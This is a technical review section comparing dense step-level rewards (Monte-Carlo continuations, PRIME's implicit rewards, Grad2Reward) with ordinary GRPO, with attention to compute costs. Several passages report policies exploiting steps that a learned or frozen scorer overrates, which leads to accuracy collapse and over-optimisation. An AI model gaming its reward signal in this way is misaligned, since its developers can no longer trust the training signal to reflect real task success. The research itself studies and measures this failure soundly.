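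### Grading a step by finishing the solution many times

A Monte-Carlo reward estimates whether a step helped by stopping the solution there, letting the model finish it several times, and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They cut each solution into six segments at five fixed places and sampled up to four continuations from each cut. A segment's credit is the change in the success rate from its start to its end, and they added this credit to the solution's GRPO advantage.

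The table shows an invented example of a wrong solution with an advantage of −0.58. The method assumes a success rate of 0.5 before the first segment.

| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at its end | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Change | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Credit for each token | −0.58 | −0.33 | −0.58 | −1.08 | −0.83 | −0.58 |

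The fourth segment, where the solution went wrong, now gets the largest penalty, and the useful second segment gets the smallest. An ideal DPO log-ratio also measures a change in expected reward, but as if the best policy wrote the rest of the response. Continuations measure the change for the current policy, without a trained scorer that could misjudge new wording.

### PRIME and the implicit process reward

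*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) instead trained a scorer, an implicit reward learned from labels for whole solutions, and used its log-ratios to grade the steps. On the mathematics dataset MATH, it outperformed a method that gets step labels by searching through possible continuations, while using less than 1/38 of the training data. Adding step labels did not improve it further.

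Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a training method called PRIME on this idea in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. The policy, reward model and reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. At each training step, the policy generates four solutions per problem, the verifier marks each one right or wrong, and the reward model trains on the marks. The reward for a token, $r_\phi(y_t)$, is the same kind of log-ratio that RTO uses, but the reward model learns from marks on new solutions instead of a fixed set of preference pairs. For each token, PRIME sums the rewards from that token to the end of the solution and combines the sum with the verifier's reward.

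Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code. They compared PRIME with RLOO, an algorithm close to GRPO, which they ran with only the verifier's reward. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps and ended with a reward 6.9% higher. After 240 steps, its average test score was 41.0, against 36.9 for RLOO. PRIME was still 3.7% ahead after 800 steps.

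Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds of an RLOO step. Nearly all the extra time went into updating the reward model, since both methods sampled the same number of solutions. PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 40% of the steps, and so in about half the time.

The reward model had to be updated during training. A version trained in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen was accurate at first but became less so as the policy changed. The reward models that kept learning became more accurate, much as *D2PO* found with preference labels. According to the 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, adding up imperfect step rewards lets a policy exploit steps that the scorer overrates. Singh and colleagues saw an extreme case in a pilot with three independent repetitions. Training on the scores of a frozen 7-billion-parameter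 step grader, without the verifier's reward, reduced accuracy to 4.3%, about 36 points below ordinary GRPO. Adding the verifier's reward did not prevent the collapse.

How much of PRIME's gain comes from density is less clear. Cui and colleagues also used the reward model as a critic, which predicts the result so far and subtracts the prediction from the verifier's reward $r_o(y)$. The two advantages are

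$$A_t^{\mathrm{reward}}=r_o(y)+\sum_{s\ge t}r_\phi(y_s),\qquad A_t^{\mathrm{critic}}=r_o(y)-\sum_{s<t}r_\phi(y_s).$$

Using the log-ratios as rewards worked much better. But the two formulas differ only by $\sum_s r_\phi(y_s)$, the reward model's score for the whole solution, which is the same for every token. The better version therefore adds a whole-response reward without changing how rewards vary from token to token, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dense rewards. Giving the whole score at the last token, as Zhong and colleagues did with DDPO, would be a cleaner test.

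### Why updates, tokens and hours give different answers

Singh and colleagues aimed to count all the compute that a dense reward uses. They did 1,668 training runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and specified each study's hypotheses and main comparisons in advance. Many of the runs tested ways of choosing training problems, and the matched-compute tests of dense rewards used only the four Qwen models. Every method had the same budget of generated tokens, including continuations that were later discarded in training. They also compared the methods at equal training time in GPU-hours.

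Training Qwen2.5-1.5B with the Monte-Carlo reward, using four continuations per cut, gave accuracy 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower for the same number of tokens and 7.8 points lower for the same training time.

The tokens used for continuations explain most of the reversal. If five cuts divide a solution evenly, finishing it once from each cut takes 5/6 + 4/6 + 3/6 + 2/6 + 1/6 = 2.5 times as many tokens as the solution itself. Four continuations per cut take 10 times as many, so about 10 of every 11 tokens go into continuations. The measured share was 91%. On the same token budget, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and training with the Monte-Carlo reward made 50.

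The gap is smaller in hours because the continuations take little time for their length. A GPU can generate them in large batches, and training doesn't compute gradients for them. Using the whole token budget took 0.14 hours with the Monte-Carlo reward and 0.43 hours with ordinary GRPO.

The table shows percentage-point differences from ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The Monte-Carlo results come from a repeat with 12 new seeds, so they differ slightly from those in the first study. The critic results come from 24 seeds.

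| Dense reward | Updates within the token budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One continuation per cut | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Two continuations | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Four continuations | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Critic, change in predicted success | – | – | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction subtracted from the outcome | – | – | +0.7 | −0.7 |

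The size of the deficit at equal tokens depends on the set-up. These runs limited solutions to 380 tokens, and 73% of the untrained model's solutions hit that limit. Much of the early learning was therefore learning to finish within the limit, which a method with 584 updates has far more chances to do. When the limit was 768 tokens, the four-continuation reward's deficit fell from 14.3 points to 6.6. The deficit appeared in every setting, including three Qwen3 models (8 to 10 points, with three seeds each) and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

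### Cheaper dense rewards

Using fewer continuations saves compute without making the updates much noisier. Random variation between continuations accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of an update, even though four samples give a rough estimate of any single success rate. But one continuation per cut still used 70% of the tokens.

The critics in the last two rows of the table need no continuations. A simple regression predicts from the policy's hidden representations whether the solution will succeed, and the researchers refitted it at each step on earlier solutions. At equal tokens, both versions scored within two points of ordinary GRPO. The version that subtracts its prediction from the outcome was 0.7 points ahead, but only at the final evaluation. Fitting a critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time both versions scored slightly below GRPO.

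These equal-time comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its tokens, so a Monte-Carlo run ends after a third to a half of the time that GRPO needs for its full budget. A slow starter might catch up later. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study, with the longer token limit and eight seeds, in which each dense reward had as much time as GRPO's full run. Accuracy differed from GRPO's as follows:

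- with four continuations per cut, it was 3.3 points lower;
- with one continuation per cut, it was 1.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance;
- with an adaptation of the published method VinePPO, which takes four optimiser steps on each batch, it was 1.1 points lower;
- with a variant that also trains on the continuations instead of discarding them, it was 5.2 points lower.

The VinePPO adaptation learned fastest at first and then levelled off. It would have tied with GRPO if the comparison had stopped at the original token budget. In this case, a dense reward sped up early learning without leading to a better policy.

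VinePPO beat GRPO in its original experiments, which used nine continuations at every reasoning step and a different training recipe. The adaptation keeps VinePPO's way of assigning credit but not the rest of the recipe, so the new result doesn't refute the old one. The methods tested at matched compute did not include PRIME, and Singh and colleagues note that a separately trained implicit reward could have a different balance of compute and benefit.

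### A reward can point the right way and still do harm

Researchers can check a dense reward with a gradient test before a full training run. They compute the update that the reward would produce on a fixed batch of solutions, then compare the update's direction with a separate estimate of the direction that raises accuracy.

The version used by Singh and colleagues isolates the part of the dense update that is specific to dense credit. Any method that gives all the tokens in a solution the same credit produces an update of the form $\sum_g c_g q_g$, where $q_g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of solution $g$. The test removes whatever such a sum can reproduce from both the dense update and the accuracy gradient, then takes the cosine between the remainders. A cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

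The Monte-Carlo reward had an average cosine of 0.84. When the researchers shuffled its values among the segments of each solution, the cosine fell to −0.01, so the match depends on crediting the right segments. A PRIME-style implicit reward also had a cosine of −0.01, but it was the log-ratio of the policy itself to the reference model. PRIME and RTO both use a separately trained model as the scorer, so this result is weak evidence about either method.

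Accuracy could fall during training even when the cosine was high. In a separate study with 32 updates per run, the researchers centred the dense credit so that it averaged zero within each solution, rescaled it, and added it with a weight $\alpha$. Accuracy was within three points of ordinary GRPO at weights from 0.25 to 1, but 12.4 points lower than GRPO at a weight of 5. In the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed above 0.96 throughout.

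The weight $\alpha$ on the dense credit can determine whether training reinforces or discourages a step. Suppose, as an invented example, that a correct solution has an advantage of 0.58 and one of its steps has a dense credit of −0.4. With $\alpha=1$, the step's total credit is 0.18, so training still makes it more probable. With $\alpha=5$, the total is −1.42, so training strongly discourages it. Because the dense credit averages zero, it adds no information about whether the whole solution was right, and at a high weight it can outweigh the verifier's signal. The cosine doesn't reflect this effect because it leaves out the whole-solution part of the update and measures only direction.

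The high-weight policies' next-token predictions also became much less certain, and their KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimisation of the dense reward, even though that reward passed the gradient test.

The researchers tried a second test that also accounts for noise and compute. By this measure, the four-continuation reward was 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The test correctly predicted the order of the three Monte-Carlo rewards at equal tokens. Its accuracy forecasts were too high for all five rewards in the table, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. It predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points for the two critics, which actually led by 0.2 and 0.0. With errors this large, the test can be used to rule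 out a reward that takes a great deal of compute, but not to confirm a gain of one or two points.

### Grad2Reward, a contrary result on open-ended tasks

Many requests have no single correct answer for a verifier to check. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied medical consultation and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, answering "True" or "False" for each criterion. Ordinary GRPO would turn these verdicts into one score for the whole answer.

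Grad2Reward traces each positive verdict back to the words that produced it. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $z$ is the verdict, then

$$b_t=\big(\nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\mathrm{judge}}(z)\big)^{\!\top}e_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}},\qquad r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y).$$

The score $b_t$ approximates how much the token contributed to the verdict. The next formula turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the reward. The parameter $\tau$ sets how unequal the shares are. As with ABC, the shares are always positive, so one verdict can't reward some tokens and penalise others. Criteria that the answer fails contribute no token rewards, so the method does not locate the omission or mistake that caused the failure.

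The policy then trains with a version of GRPO in which each token's advantage depends on the rewards from that token to the end of the response. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, graded the final policies, which makes it less likely that they scored well only by fitting the judge used in training. With Llama-3.1-8B, Grad2Reward scored 68.9 on the ResearchQA dataset, against 65.9 for ordinary GRPO and 67.0 for RuscaRL, a stronger method with a whole-response reward. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Grad2Reward beat RuscaRL by 3.8 points on the medical dataset HealthBench and by 1.1 on ResearchQA.

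These results favour dense rewards on tasks closer to ordinary chat than competition mathematics is, but they don't establish an advantage at equal compute. Zhang and colleagues report the efficiency gain as fewer training steps, and each Grad2Reward step takes more compute than an ordinary one because it needs a backward pass through the judge for every criterion the answer meets. The extra compute is probably modest compared with what sampling continuations would take, since the method generates no extra tokens. A comparison in GPU-hours, with several seeds, would show whether dense rewards still do better.

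### Costs and baselines in preference training

Most dense rewards for preference training also avoid the heavy compute that made the Monte-Carlo reward uncompetitive. RTO scores responses that PPO has already sampled, and PPO already runs the reference model on them for the KL penalty. The DPO model adds one forward pass per response, plus a single training run beforehand. PRIME needs more compute because it keeps updating its scorer, but its steps took only 28% longer. The case against sampling continuations is therefore weak evidence against log-ratio rewards. It would apply more strongly to a chat method that sampled continuations, because a reward model would also have to score each one.

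The result also may not transfer directly to learned rewards. Ordinary GRPO did better in the mathematics experiments because it used the tokens it saved for hundreds of extra updates, and those updates helped because the verifier's reward was reliable. With a learned reward, extra updates can make a policy worse, as they did after step 150 in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A dense reward that uses more compute per update could therefore produce the better policy if the ordinary method had already reached its best checkpoint.

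Compute still matters in preference training. Each step of S2T-RLHF, for example, takes longer than a step of ordinary RLHF, so its gain needs to exceed what ordinary RLHF would get from the extra time. RTO's data efficiency doesn't show that it does better at equal compute, because that efficiency is measured in prompts, not GPU-hours. For methods built on DPO, a longer DPO run would not be a fair baseline, because DPO can get worse with further training. A developer with twice the compute would be more likely to use it to try other settings.

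Singh and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate can raise accuracy about as much as a new method does. On Qwen3-0.6B, choosing problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points at equal tokens, and the gain held up on new seeds and new problems. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised accuracy on the same model by 1.9 points. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, doubling the rate for the whole run lowered accuracy by about three points, so the best rate has to be found separately for each model.

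Several of the gains from dense rewards in preference training are no larger than this. Some of them may come from different settings, such as the higher learning rate used for GAW-PO. A convincing comparison would give the ordinary method the same GPU-hours, including the hours spent searching for good settings.
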